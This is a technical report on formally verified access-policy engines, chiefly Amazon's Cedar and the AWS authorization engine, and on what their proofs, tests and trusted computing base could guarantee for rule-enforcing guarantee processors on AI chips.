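# Formally verified policy engines and what their proofs could guarantee on AI chips

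## Policy engines, correctness proofs and the trusted computing base

A policy engine is a program that checks a request against written access rules and returns allow or deny. Any system with more than one user needs rules for who may do what, and a policy engine applies them outside the application's own code. A mistake in the engine can give an intruder access or deny it to an owner, so several teams have gone beyond testing and proved parts of their engines correct, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Other teams have done the same for compilers, operating-system kernels and firmware, the software layers on which an engine depends.

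*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip and a second, auditable processor. This guarantee processor would monitor how the chip is used and could block it when a job breaks a rule, such as a cap on the computation spent on training one model. The power to change the rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Rival states would depend on the same device, so none of them could simply take its maker's word that the policy engine applies the rules correctly. The rules would also keep changing, and the chip might stop working unless its guarantee processor installed new firmware every three months or so. A proof about one set of rules may no longer hold after the next update, whereas a proof that the engine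 correctly applies every possible set of rules would still hold as long as nobody changed the engine.

### From rule text to decision

In this report, a policy is the whole set of written rules on which requests a system permits and which it forbids. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a convenient example for learning the parts, although its developers call each rule a policy. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain why such a language is useful. Programmers often write access checks into application code as nested conditions, where one missing "not" changes who has access, and an auditor has to read the program to find out who does. When the rules are in a separate text, the application makes a single call to the policy engine. The call carries a request, which names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, along with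 a record of circumstances called the context. The application also supplies stored data about its users and resources.

The rule below is an example written for this report in Cedar's syntax, and later sections return to it. It permits a computing job if the firmware version is at least 7 and either the job's operation count is at most $10^{26}$ or the job's region is "treaty".

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"runJob", resource)
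when {
  (context.ops <= 100000000000 || context.region == "treaty")
  && context.firmware >= 7
};
```

`||` means "or" and `&&` means "and". Cedar's integers are 64-bit and cannot exceed about $9.2 \times 10^{18}$, so the rule counts operations in units of $10^{15}$, and the limit of $10^{26}$ operations appears as $10^{11}$. The conversion has to round up so that a job one operation over the limit counts as $10^{11}+1$ units and fails the test, since rounding down would let it through.

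Existing chips have a counterpart to the firmware clause, called rollback protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a device checks the firmware's version number against a value in secure memory and refuses old versions. A rule like the firmware clause would keep jobs off any chip that still runs firmware with a known flaw.

The engine first parses the text into a tree of operations. In Cedar, `&&` binds more tightly than `||`, so without the inner brackets the rule would permit any job under the limit, whatever its firmware, and would apply the firmware test only to the treaty region.

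The next step is type-checking. The rule writer supplies a schema, which lists the fields a request can contain and the type of value each one holds. Here, `ops` and `firmware` are whole numbers and `region` is text. A checker, called the validator in Cedar, compares each rule with the schema and rejects rules that misspell a field name or compare a number with text. This step is optional in Cedar, so an engine will run rules that have never passed it.

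Evaluation happens when a request arrives. Take a job of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations in the treaty region on firmware 7:

- `context.ops` is $3 \times 10^{11}$, so the comparison with $10^{11}$ gives false.
- The region is "treaty", so the bracket as a whole gives true.
- 7 is at least 7, so the rule as a whole gives true.

Now take a smaller job, $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, in some other region on firmware 6. The count is $5 \times 10^{10}$ units and passes. The engine skips the region test, because one true operand already settles an "or". The firmware test gives false, and so does the rule. (With the inner brackets missing, this job would have passed.)

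What remains is to combine the results of all the rules into one decision. If $S$ is the set of rules that came out true for the request,

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases}\text{allow} & \text{if } S \text{ contains a permit rule and no forbid rule}\\ \text{deny} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The engine therefore allows the large treaty job. It denies the small job, although no rule forbids it, because no permit rule matches. Cedar's documentation calls this an implicit deny. An explicit deny comes from a forbid rule, which overrides any permit. If someone adds a rule forbidding every job above $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations in any region, the treaty job matches both a permit and a forbid, and the engine denies it. The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS had already combined rules this way in its older Identity and Access Management service. The method suits a regime with several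 rule-makers, since a party that adds a forbid rule knows that no one else's permit can undo it.

Errors are an exception, because the engine ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation and decides on the rest, as Cedar's security notes warn. This is cautious for a permit rule, since the request loses a possible ground for approval, but risky for a forbid rule, since the prohibition no longer applies to that request. An error can occur when a rule reads a field that the request lacks or when its arithmetic exceeds the 64-bit range. Type-checking catches the missing field, provided that requests match the schema, but a rule that passes can still overflow. The example rule cannot overflow because it only makes comparisons.

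### Four claims that share the word "verified"

People who call a policy system "verified" may mean any of four things, and the differences are large.

They may mean a property of the rules, such as "no job ever runs on firmware older than 7". This is a claim about the policy text under the language's intended meaning. It holds for the example rule but not for the version without brackets. Proving it does not show that the engine evaluates the text as the language definition requires.

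A claim that a policy engine is formally verified may refer to a proof about a model of the engine. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe a compact version of Cedar's engine written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. They proved, among other things, that a satisfied forbid rule always leads to a deny, that a request with no satisfied permit rule is denied, and that the order of the rules does not affect the decision. The engine that customers run is a separate program written in Rust, and it is linked to the Lean version by differential testing, which means running both on the same inputs and comparing the answers. Properties like these are also weaker than they appear, because an engine that denied every request would satisfy all three.

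A stronger claim is functional correctness of the running code. It needs a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do, and a proof that the program returns what the specification requires on every input. For an engine with policy $C$, request $\sigma$ and stored data $\mu$, the claim is

$$\forall\, C, \sigma, \mu:\quad \text{engine}(C, \sigma, \mu) = \text{spec}(C, \sigma, \mu).$$

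The deny-everything engine fails here because the specification requires it to allow the large treaty job. An engine with the right logic but one error in how it handles `>=` also fails.

Lastly, "verified" may mean only that the code never crashes and never reads or writes memory it should not touch. This is useful because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it does not rule out wrong answers. An engine that treated `>=` as `>` could run for years without crashing and still reject every job on firmware 7. Writers often call code verified without saying which property was proved. For example, Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic of control processors on NVIDIA's chips "appears to be formally verified", but they do not name the property, which anyone planning to put a rule engine on those processors would need to know.

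### How a machine establishes a claim

A proof assistant is software that checks a proof step by step. The main ones in this field are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. A person states a theorem and writes the proof, usually with help from automatic search. One simple example is the theorem that a forbid overrides a permit. The Lean model of Cedar's authorizer collects the satisfied forbid and permit rules. It returns allow if there is at least one satisfied permit and no satisfied forbid, and otherwise returns deny. So if any forbid rule is satisfied, the result is deny. The proof covers every policy and every request because it doesn't depend on a particular one.

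The search tools that help write proofs are large and may contain bugs. Lean therefore translates each finished proof into a minimal language and passes it to a small program, the kernel, which accepts or rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this separation also lets other programs recheck an exported proof. Carneiro (2024) built such a checker, *Lean4Lean*, which runs 20 to 50 percent slower than Lean's own kernel and can recheck all of Lean's mathematics library.

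Kernels can have faults. In August 2026 Red Hat (2026) opened a medium-severity security report on a flaw in how Rocq's kernel checks recursive definitions. The check missed certain calls, so someone who knew about the flaw could prove any statement. An honest author is unlikely to trigger such a flaw by accident. The Lean manual accordingly distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For malicious proofs, it recommends writing the theorem statement in a trusted file, building the proof in isolation and replaying it through the kernel. States that distrust one another would presumably want this stricter procedure too. Such procedures cannot establish whether the theorem means what its readers think it means.

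An SMT solver works differently and needs no human to write the argument. It takes a logical formula over numbers, strings and other data and searches for values that make the formula true, or shows that none exist. To establish a property of the rules, an analyst has a tool translate the policy into a formula, adds the opposite of the desired property, and runs the solver. With $n$ for the operation count in units of $10^{15}$, $r$ for the region and $v$ for the firmware version, the claim that no job runs on firmware older than 7 becomes a search for values satisfying

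$$(n \le 10^{11} \lor r = \text{"treaty"}) \land v \ge 7 \land v < 7.$$

No number is both at least 7 and below 7, so the solver reports that the formula has no solution, and the property holds for every request. Testing every request would be infeasible, because two 64-bit numbers alone make $2^{128}$ combinations, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If the analyst replaces $v < 7$ with $n > 10^{11}$ to check whether any job above the limit can run, the solver returns a case such as $n = 10^{11}+1$, $r$ = "treaty", $v = 7$. The analyst must decide whether that case is a loophole or an intended use of the treaty exception. AWS runs this kind of search on its customers' access rules with a tool named Zelkova. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* gives the example of checking whether any member of the public can reach a storage folder.

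An analysis is only reliable if the policies are translated correctly into formulas. It is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it fails, and complete if every violation it reports is real. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its translation into formulas could be both sound and complete, and left general loops out of the language.

### The trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base, or TCB, consists of the parts that must work correctly for its security claim to hold. "Trusted" here means that people have to rely on these parts, whether or not they have good reason to. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as including hardware, firmware and software, "the combination responsible for enforcing a security policy". A machine-checked proof can replace reliance on a component, but the proof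 itself depends on the specification, the proof checker and whatever the theorem assumes about the world. Here, the TCB includes those dependencies too.

The size of the TCB depends on the claim. According to Lean's website, in its presentation of Cedar, developers need to trust only the small kernel, not the rest of the toolchain. That is fair for the claim that Cedar's model has a certain property, assuming the theorem states that property correctly. To claim that a live service denies the requests it should, one must also trust the Rust program, its compiler, the operating system and the processor. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes a case that shows this gap. Over 105 million test runs of a program proved in Lean, the application code produced no memory errors, but the runs revealed two bugs outside what the proofs covered.

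The engine's input data also belongs on the list. Cedar does not check who a user is, and its developers leave it to the application to keep attackers away from the data that decisions depend on. In the example, the engine compares whatever number arrives as `context.ops`. If a faulty or doctored counter records a tenth of the true figure, a job of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations outside the treaty region arrives as $5 \times 10^{10}$ units. An engine with a complete proof of functional correctness will allow that job on firmware 7.

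## Cedar: a proved model and a separately written engine tested against it

Cedar's developers prove properties of a model and test the Rust engine against it, an approach they call verification-guided development. No one has proved functional correctness for the engine itself, which is what customers run.

### The language and what it leaves out

A Cedar rule opens with its effect, permit or forbid. The scope follows in brackets and can limit the rule to certain principals, actions and resources, and optional conditions come last. The earlier example rule left its principal and resource open. A second made-up rule restricts the resource:

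```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"runJob",
        resource in Site::"uninspected");
```

Users, chips, sites and anything else a rule can name are entities in Cedar. Each has a type and an identifier, and may have attributes and parents. A chip might belong to a cluster and the cluster to a site, so the parent links form a hierarchy, which must not contain cycles. For each entity $a$ the application supplies the full set of ancestors, $h(a)$, and the engine only has to look in that set:

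$$(a \text{ in } b) = \text{true} \iff a = b \ \text{ or }\ b \in h(a).$$

The rule therefore covers every chip at the site without listing them. Groups of users work the same way. But Cutler and colleagues define `in` so that an entity missing from the supplied data has no ancestors, and the test returns false without raising an error. If the application leaves out a chip's record, this forbid rule will not match and the job may run.

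Cedar's designers left out general loops, input and output, and any state that a rule could change. The engine evaluates an expression by evaluating its smaller parts and combining the results, so evaluation always ends. Most operators take constant time, and the few that loop take linear time. Because a rule cannot change any state, it cannot keep a running total. To cap the computation spent on one model over many jobs, the application would have to add up the computation used by each job and pass the total to the engine.

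Cedar rules also cannot range over all entities, as in "every chip at this site has firmware 7". SMT solvers can time out on such formulas, so leaving them out helps keep the rules analysable.

Guaranteed termination does not limit running time or memory. Cedar sets no maximum size for rules or requests, and according to its security notes, services should set one. On a small processor inside a chip enclosure, that size limit would be part of the security design.

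### The model and its theorems

The model is an executable program that decides requests, and it also defines what Cedar should do. The team first wrote it in Dafny, a language whose checker tries to prove stated properties automatically. According to the proposal to replace Dafny (Cedar, 2023), this automation suited the basic security properties but not the long proof about the type-checker, which needed far more detailed steps to stay fast and maintainable. The team began moving to Lean in October 2023 and retired the Dafny version in March 2024.

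Disselkoen and colleagues count 1,673 lines in the Lean model and 15,693 in the Rust production code. The Rust code's optimisations and diagnostic messages explain some of the difference. Another 4,114 lines are parsers, which have no counterpart in the model.

Write $\text{sat}(c)$ when rule $c$ comes out true for request $\sigma$ and stored data $\mu$. For every policy $C$, the two central theorems about the authorizer are

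$$\begin{aligned}
\exists\, c \in \text{forbids}(C).\ \text{sat}(c) \ &\Rightarrow\ \text{authorize}(C,\sigma,\mu) = \text{deny},\\
\neg\exists\, c \in \text{permits}(C).\ \text{sat}(c) \ &\Rightarrow\ \text{authorize}(C,\sigma,\mu) = \text{deny}.
\end{aligned}$$

A forbid overrides any permit, and requests are denied by default. The separately listed "explicit allow" theorem (if a request is allowed, some permit rule matched) is the contrapositive of the default-deny theorem. The theorem on rule order also covers duplicate rules. None of these theorems requires the engine to allow any request. The requirement to allow requests is in the model's definition, and only testing connects it to the Rust engine.

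The slicing theorem concerns speed. A service with many thousands of rules does not want to evaluate all of them for each request. It can file each rule under the principal and resource named in its scope, with "any" where the scope names none. For a request, it then looks up only the combinations that could match: the principal, its ancestors or "any", paired with the resource, its ancestors or "any". If the principal has two ancestors and the resource has one, that makes $4 \times 3 = 12$ lookups, however many rules there are. The theorem says that no rule left out of the slice could have matched:

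$$c \in C \,\land\, c \notin \text{slice}(\sigma, C) \ \Rightarrow\ \neg\,\text{sat}(c).$$

The slice therefore gives the same decision as the full policy. A slicing error that left out a relevant forbid rule could make the engine allow what the rule prohibits. In tests by Cutler and colleagues on policies built from templates, slicing made authorization 10 to 18 times faster on average.

The hardest proof concerns the type-checker. If the validator accepts a rule under a schema, and the request and stored data conform to that schema, then

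$$\text{eval}(c, \sigma, \mu) \neq \text{type error}.$$

The validator has to follow the order of evaluation to get this right. If the schema marks `region` as optional, the validator rejects a rule that reads `context.region` directly but accepts `context has region && context.region == "treaty"`, because the engine reads the field only after the first test succeeds. It records which optional fields each test has shown to be present. It also checks each rule separately for every combination of action, principal type and resource type that the schema allows, so it does not reject a rule over a case that cannot arise. The soundness theorem matters most for forbids, since the engine would ignore a forbid rule that failed with an error.

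This proof and its supporting lemmas fill most of the 4,686 lines of proof about the validator, and AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that the work took 18 person-days. The proofs about the evaluator and authorizer take only 347 lines. Lean also requires a proof that every recursive function terminates, and writing those proofs exposed an input on which the validator's definition would have run forever. The team found three more validator bugs while attempting the soundness proof, bringing the number of bugs it credits to proof to four.

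### Testing the Rust engine against the model

A generator produces the policy, stored data and request for each differential test. If it produced them independently, most rules would refer to fields or entities that do not exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error handling. The Cedar team therefore generates a schema first, then data that fit it, then rules and requests that use those data. A second generator deliberately makes rules with type errors. In a typical run of the first generator, 35.5 percent of the conditions were still just "true" or "false" and tested very little. Adding a generator for richer expressions reduced that share to 9.7 percent.

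The parser has no model to compare with, so the team tests properties of the Rust code directly. One such test prints a rule as text, parses the text and checks that the same rule comes back.

Disselkoen and colleagues list 21 bugs found by the two kinds of testing. Comparison with the model found 10, with 6 in evaluation and authorization and 4 in the validator. Property tests found the other 11: 6 in parsing and printing, 2 in the formatter and 3 cases where the validator accepted a rule that then caused a type error. The team found those 3 cases before finishing the soundness proof. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024) gives a slightly earlier count of 25 bugs from differential testing and 4 from failed proofs. The count of 21 is safer because it is itemised, and Shah's 25 may already include the 4 proof bugs.

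Not all 21 were faults in the Rust code. In one case the model wrongly rejected a valid internet address, and in others the two programs merely used different names for the same function. Among the more serious cases, the Rust engine accepted octal numbers in addresses, where 010 means 8, while the model did not. The team traced an address-parsing bug to an outside Rust package and eventually wrote its own parser. The two programs also measured the length of a string in different units, so the designers dropped that feature from the language.

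### The nine bugs that testing missed

Käldström (2026) said in a conference talk, *Verifying Cedar Policy’s correctness with property-based and differential response testing*, that nine bugs had escaped detection. An appendix by Disselkoen and colleagues lists the same number but describes the list as "several missed", so nine is a minimum.

| Component | Fault | Why the tests missed it |
|---|---|---|
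| Evaluator | Implemented the `in` operator incorrectly | The generator produced no input that triggered it |
| Evaluator | Accepted text that is not a valid decimal number | Triggering input too hard to generate |
| Policy parser | Crashed on some malformed rules | The generator made only well-formed rules |
| Policy parser | Accepted some malformed rules | The generator made only well-formed rules |
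| Public interface | Could crash when filling in a rule template | No test called this function |
| Public interface | Failed to convert some valid rules to JSON | No test called this function |
| Schema parser | Accepted unknown attributes | No test used malformed schemas |
| Validator | Ran forever on some inputs | Triggering input too hard to generate |
| Validator | Checked rules made from templates incorrectly | No test called this function |

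The tests missed the bug that made the validator run forever, but the termination proof exposed it. Contrary to the talk's wording, then, at most eight of the nine bugs got past both the tests and the proofs.

The fault in the `in` operator is the most worrying. The operator is central to the language and the model defines it in a line or two, but the theorems about the model could not catch the mistake because it was in the Rust code. A rule like the one about uninspected sites depends entirely on this operator. The developers fixed all nine faults.

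### Security advisories

Six advisories published in 2026 describe faults in Cedar project software, none of them in the Rust evaluator or authorizer. These six are not a complete list.

Three of the flaws concern CedarJava, the package through which Java programs call the Rust engine. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026), the package could confuse a record with an entity as data passed from Java to Rust. A second flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026), let an attacker insert Cedar expressions through text that the package failed to escape. OSV rates the severity of both at 8.8 out of 10. The third made some comparisons of entity identifiers in Java return wrong results. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-4r9r-4425-74p7*, it affected only applications that made such comparisons themselves, not Cedar's decisions, which the Rust code computes.

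The fourth concerns a package that connects Cedar to Express, a JavaScript web framework. The package used the full web address, including the query string, to match each request to a Cedar action, but Express used only the path to choose which code to run. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cedar-Policy/Authorization-for-Expressjs package* (2026) reports that an attacker could bypass authorization by altering the query string. A complete proof of the Rust engine would not have prevented any of the four.

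The last two are in a separate engine written in Go. Käldström says Cedar's stored collection of millions of test cases made this second implementation feasible. Errors in the Go engine could still change decisions. In February, the security firm Aikido (2026) reported that it applied time-zone offsets in the wrong direction. Midnight at an offset of +5 hours is 19:00 the previous day in universal time, but the engine read it as 05:00, so a deadline in a rule would be off by ten hours. In April, Aikido reported that the same engine treated any JSON record with text fields named `type` and `id` as an entity and silently dropped its other fields. An attacker could use this to cause an error in a forbid rule, which would then have no effect.

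### Why the developers test the Rust code and do not prove it

For the Rust engine, the evidence is that

$$\text{rust}(C,\sigma,\mu) = \text{model}(C,\sigma,\mu) \quad \text{for every tested } (C,\sigma,\mu),$$

and the tested inputs, though they run to millions a night, are a tiny share of the possible ones. Functional correctness would require the equation to hold for all of them. The gap matters more against an attacker than against accidents. A random generator finds a fault only if it happens to produce an input that triggers it, while an attacker can read the open-source code and construct one. The developers do get one guarantee without testing: they write only in the safe subset of Rust, whose compiler rules out memory errors.

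Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to close the gap. One was to write the production engine in Lean, prove it equal to the model and deploy the C code that Lean's compiler generates. The Lean authorizer was fast enough, taking a median of 6 microseconds per input in differential tests, compared with 10 for the Rust one. They decided against it because few programmers know Lean and it lacks many of the libraries that a production system needs. Someone debugging a failure might also have to step through generated C and work back to the Lean source. And because C does not prevent memory errors, a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole.

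The other way was to verify the Rust code directly with a tool such as Aeneas or Verus. In 2024 the Cedar team judged that these tools were not yet ready. They could not handle much of Rust's standard library, supported only some styles of code and sometimes failed on large programs. Developers would also have had to rewrite code in unnatural ways at each release to keep the proofs working.

These were reasonable grounds for a cloud product that changes often, and the authors expected the trade-offs to shift as the tools improved. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) applies one of those tools to cryptographic code. A guarantee processor would also face different trade-offs, because its engine could be much smaller and change less often, and rival states would have more reason to pay for a proof. AWS chose proved code for the engine behind its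 own cloud services.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) proposes another alternative, which is to generate the enforcement code from the specification and prove that the two correspond. It criticises Cedar's link between model and engine as "sampled by tests". Its own language can express fewer rules than Cedar, and it concedes that both approaches only change what must be trusted.

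### The model and the release process in 2026

Cedar began as an AWS project, but in October 2025 the CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, accepted it at its entry level, called Sandbox. Käldström, a maintainer who works at a company other than AWS, says that the project releases a new version only if the differential and property tests pass, and that a new feature stays experimental until it has a Lean model and both kinds of test. The nightly tests now run for about 12 hours, up from 6 hours per target in the 2024 account.

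Cedar's developers have kept the model up to date with the language. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes Lean tools that analyse rules with an SMT solver and cover every feature of Cedar 4.4. It also reports that adding entity tags to the underlying model took one person-day, a new kind of entity type took three, and dates and times took 26. Dates and times took longer partly because the written proposal was ambiguous, and the developers had to settle what it meant before they could model it.

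Outsiders can also recheck the proofs without relying on Lean's own kernel. The Lean project publishes a comparison of independent proof checkers, and its *Test "cedar"* runs them on a 15.9-million-line export of the whole Cedar formalization. Several accept it, the fastest in about ten seconds. A government that distrusted AWS could repeat that check on its own machines, but it would still have only test results for the Rust engine.

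## The AWS authorization engine: proved code replacing a system in service

Amazon proved the program that authorizes requests across its cloud, whereas Cedar's developers proved a model and tested their engine against it. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how a team spent four years replacing an engine that handled over a billion requests a second for more than 200 services. The new engine had to return the same answers as the old one, because customers had written their access rules around the old engine's behaviour. It went into service in early 2024.

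The old engine was a Java program about ten years old. Its owners found it increasingly hard to be sure that a complex change was safe, since one missed fault could disrupt many customers. Testing could not cover every case. McLaughlin (2022), in *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, notes that the guide to the rule language is 111 pages long and that a single request can involve dozens of policies and dozens of variables.

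The team first considered proving the existing Java code correct, but the available tools handled its exceptions and in-place changes to data poorly. They instead wrote a new engine in Dafny, the language of Cedar's first model. Dafny's verifier turns statements about what the code must return into formulas for an SMT solver.

### Recovering the specification

No document described exactly what the old engine did, so the team worked it out from the Java source and from public and internal documentation. Documentation alone would have left gaps. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that follows AWS's published description and compared it with the real engine on about 1,500 cases. The description missed two edge cases, and AWS has since corrected it.

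Chakarov and colleagues wanted a specification they could run to compare its results with the old engine's. In early 2020 Dafny could not yet produce the Java code their test tools needed, so they spent about two months writing a 1,100-line stand-in in Scala, a language that works alongside Java. Like Cedar's developers, they wrote generators that made rules and requests likely to match. After about three person-months, the tests covered 83 percent of the instructions and had exposed 13 differences between the early specification and the old engine.

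The team then moved the specification to Dafny and proved 52 lemmas about it. These small theorems state what a user of the rule language would expect, for example that a matching deny rule always overrides an allow. A failed proof would have pointed to a mistake in the specification or to unexpected behaviour in the old engine. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 other Dafny users for *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, and one described a similar way of finding theorems, by generalising existing tests.

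### Wildcard matching: a short definition and a fast loop

AWS rules can contain patterns, in which `*` stands for any run of characters, including none, and `?` stands for exactly one. Write $p_0$ for the first character of pattern $p$ and $p'$ for the rest, use $t_0$ and $t'$ in the same way for the text $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the empty text. The specification defines "$p$ matches $t$" as

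$$
m(p,t)=\begin{cases}
\text{true} & \text{if } p=\varepsilon \text{ and } t=\varepsilon\\
\text{false} & \text{if } p=\varepsilon \text{ and } t\neq\varepsilon\\
p_0=\texttt{*}\ \land\ m(p',\varepsilon) & \text{if } p\neq\varepsilon \text{ and } t=\varepsilon\\
m(p',t)\ \lor\ m(p,t') & \text{if } p_0=\texttt{*} \text{ and } t\neq\varepsilon\\
(p_0=t_0\ \lor\ p_0=\texttt{?})\ \land\ m(p',t') & \text{otherwise.}
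\end{cases}
$$

The fourth line handles the star, which either stops matching or matches one more character. A reader can check this definition in a few minutes. One of the 52 lemmas confirms that two stars in a row mean the same as one.

Run as a program, though, the definition can take exponential time. For example, suppose the pattern is ten copies of `*a` followed by `b`, and the text is thirty a's. The text contains no b, so the answer is false, but the program returns this only after trying every way of pairing the pattern's ten a's with ten of the thirty in the text. There are $\binom{30}{10}$, or about 30 million, ways to do this. Anyone allowed to write rules could stall the engine with such a pattern.

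The usual faster method walks through the pattern and the text together and remembers only the most recent star. When a character fails to match, it goes back to that star and lets it absorb one more character, without ever reconsidering earlier stars. It is not obvious that this finds every match, and a slip could make a rule apply to the wrong resource. Chakarov and colleagues wrote a loop whose running time grows only quadratically with the length of the input, and proved that

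$$\forall\, p, t:\quad \text{loop}(p,t) = m(p,t).$$

The whole method takes 220 lines of Dafny, of which 111 exist only for the proof. The compiler removes all 111 of those lines, which include loop invariants (statements that must hold before every pass through the loop).

The team treated the rest of the engine the same way. Almost every function in the specification has a fast counterpart, with a separate proof that the two always return the same value. Together, these proofs establish the functional correctness of the Dafny program. The program has 2,751 lines of implementation and 11,570 lines of specification and proof.

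### Proofs that broke after unrelated changes

A finished proof can stop verifying after a change unrelated to its logic, such as a software update or an edit elsewhere in the code. *Enhancing Proof Stability* (McLaughlin, Jaloyan and colleagues, 2024) calls such proofs brittle. An SMT solver uses rules of thumb to guide its search, and a trivial change in the formula can send the search down a path that never finishes. *Mariposa* (Zhou, 2023) tested 17,043 solver queries from six verification projects and found 2.6 percent unstable on the newest solver version of the time. Upgrading the solver often increased instability.

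A small share of unstable queries is enough to delay a large project. At AWS, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. A brittle proof can block correct code, though it does not let incorrect code through. A two-week delay would be serious for a flexHEG chip that depends on regular firmware updates, especially if an update fixed a security flaw.

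To deal with the problem, Chakarov and colleagues ran all proofs on one standard cloud setup, which removed differences between machines and cut checking time from 30 minutes to under 10. They also ran the solver on each proof obligation with different random seeds and measured how much its effort varied. They treated proofs with large variation as brittle and blocked code changes that made proofs much less stable.

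They then rewrote the worst proofs by hiding definitions from the solver and revealing each one only where a step needed it. They had to write out more of the argument by hand, and the proofs in the text-processing module grew from 300 lines to 1,100, but the solver's effort on the brittle parts fell about a hundredfold. Across the AWS engine, the number of brittle proof obligations fell from 41 to 4. McLaughlin, Jaloyan and colleagues had predicted that their restricted way of using Dafny would remove brittleness entirely from their projects.

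### Translation into readable Java

The engine had to run inside a larger Java system, but Dafny's existing Java compiler produced code that was slow and hard to read. The people who ran the old engine knew authorization well but were not Dafny experts, and they wanted to review the code before trusting it. The team therefore wrote its own compiler, which accepts only a restricted part of Dafny and translates it almost line by line. It produced 3,303 lines of Java that look much like handwritten code.

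Readable code let experts review the engine independently of the proofs, but producing it added an unproved compiler to the trusted computing base. Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, had already found 31 bugs in Dafny's verifier and existing compilers by feeding them random programs. Chakarov and colleagues used the same random-testing tool to compare their compiler with the standard ones, and found and fixed several bugs. They also ran a separate checker on the Java code to rule out certain common errors, such as the use of missing values. The new compiler relies on the standard one to parse programs and check their types, so a fault in that shared part would affect both compilers in the same way and the comparison would not reveal it.

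Another advantage of readable output, according to McLaughlin's slides, is that engineers can edit the Java directly in an emergency. The proof then no longer applies to the running program until someone makes the same change in Dafny and proves it again. An engine meant to reassure rival states could hardly allow such edits.

### Both engines on live requests

Throughout 2023 the team ran the new engine in parallel with the old one. Both engines evaluated the same real requests, but only the old engine's decisions took effect. The team compared decisions on 0.1 percent of samples at first and raised the share to 100 percent as disagreements became rarer.

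Shadow testing exposed 7 mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification rather than by the proofs or the tools. One arose because the developers had dropped milliseconds from dates and times to keep the specification and proofs simple. They reasoned that nobody could depend on anything finer than seconds, since a changed rule can take seconds to spread through a worldwide system. But the old engine kept the milliseconds, and the two engines sometimes disagreed on live traffic. If a rule allows access up to and including 12:00:00 and a request arrives 400 milliseconds later, an engine that drops the milliseconds reads the time as 12:00:00 and allows the request, while the old engine denies it. The proof could not reveal the problem because the specification contained the same simplification as the code.

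Other mismatches involved unusual characters and corner cases of wildcard matching. The proof showed that the fast loop agreed with its definition on every input, but the definition could still differ from what the old engine did.

The team went through eight versions of the new engine in shadow mode. The last one agreed with the old engine on $10^{15}$ samples, roughly twelve days of traffic at a billion requests a second. AWS then had the new engine make the decisions and ran the old one as the shadow. After a month without a difference, the team switched the old engine off. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports that "no one noticed" the replacement. Agreement on live traffic is strong evidence that ordinary customers will see no change. As with Cedar's tests, it is weaker evidence that the engine will withstand an attacker, and it cannot reveal a flaw that both engines share.

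The new engine cut the time per decision by an average of 65 percent across all services, making it nearly three times as fast. AWS's blog post gives a lower figure, 50 percent faster. Some of the gain came from rewriting old code. The proofs helped with the rest, because engineers could try an aggressive optimisation and immediately check that it left every decision unchanged. None of these optimisations caused a mismatch in shadow testing. Kristen Haught of AWS said in a talk, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that the engine now makes 2 billion decisions a second.

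### Building an engine with no predecessor

A guarantee processor on an AI chip would run a new engine, with no old one to compare it with. Its developers could not use the method that exposed all 20 specification errors counted above, 13 in the laboratory and 7 on live traffic. They would also have no supply of real rules and requests, which in AWS's case contained combinations that the team's own generators had missed. And they could not keep a trusted older system running in the background for the first month.

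A new rule language would also avoid some of the difficulty. Dropping milliseconds was an error only because the old engine kept them. If the new language's designers decided that times are in whole seconds, the specification would be right by definition. But a government that assumed otherwise when writing its rules would still get decisions it did not expect, and there would be no running system to reveal the misunderstanding beforehand.

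A partial substitute is to check that the specification allows only one answer for each input. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for a second program that satisfies the same specification but returns something else. The specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, was loose in this way. It did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so researchers could switch off the check for duplicates and the proof still went through. But DafnyCert's test would not have caught AWS's errors, because the AWS specification is a function and already fixes a single answer for every request. In the 7 mismatches, that answer differed from the old engine's.

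Several parties could more usefully build their own evaluators from the same written description and compare the results, much as Barnett and colleagues did with AWS's documentation. Disagreements would expose ambiguous passages, though not a misreading that everyone shared. The problem also becomes easier after the first release, because the first engine can then serve as the old system. When they later change their own engine, Chakarov and colleagues plan to prove that each new specification is backward compatible before proving the code against it.

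### What remained trusted

The proof covers the Dafny program, but the program that runs is Java, so the guarantee depends on the custom compiler translating Dafny to Java correctly. It also depends on the Java compiler, the Java runtime, the operating system and the processor working correctly.

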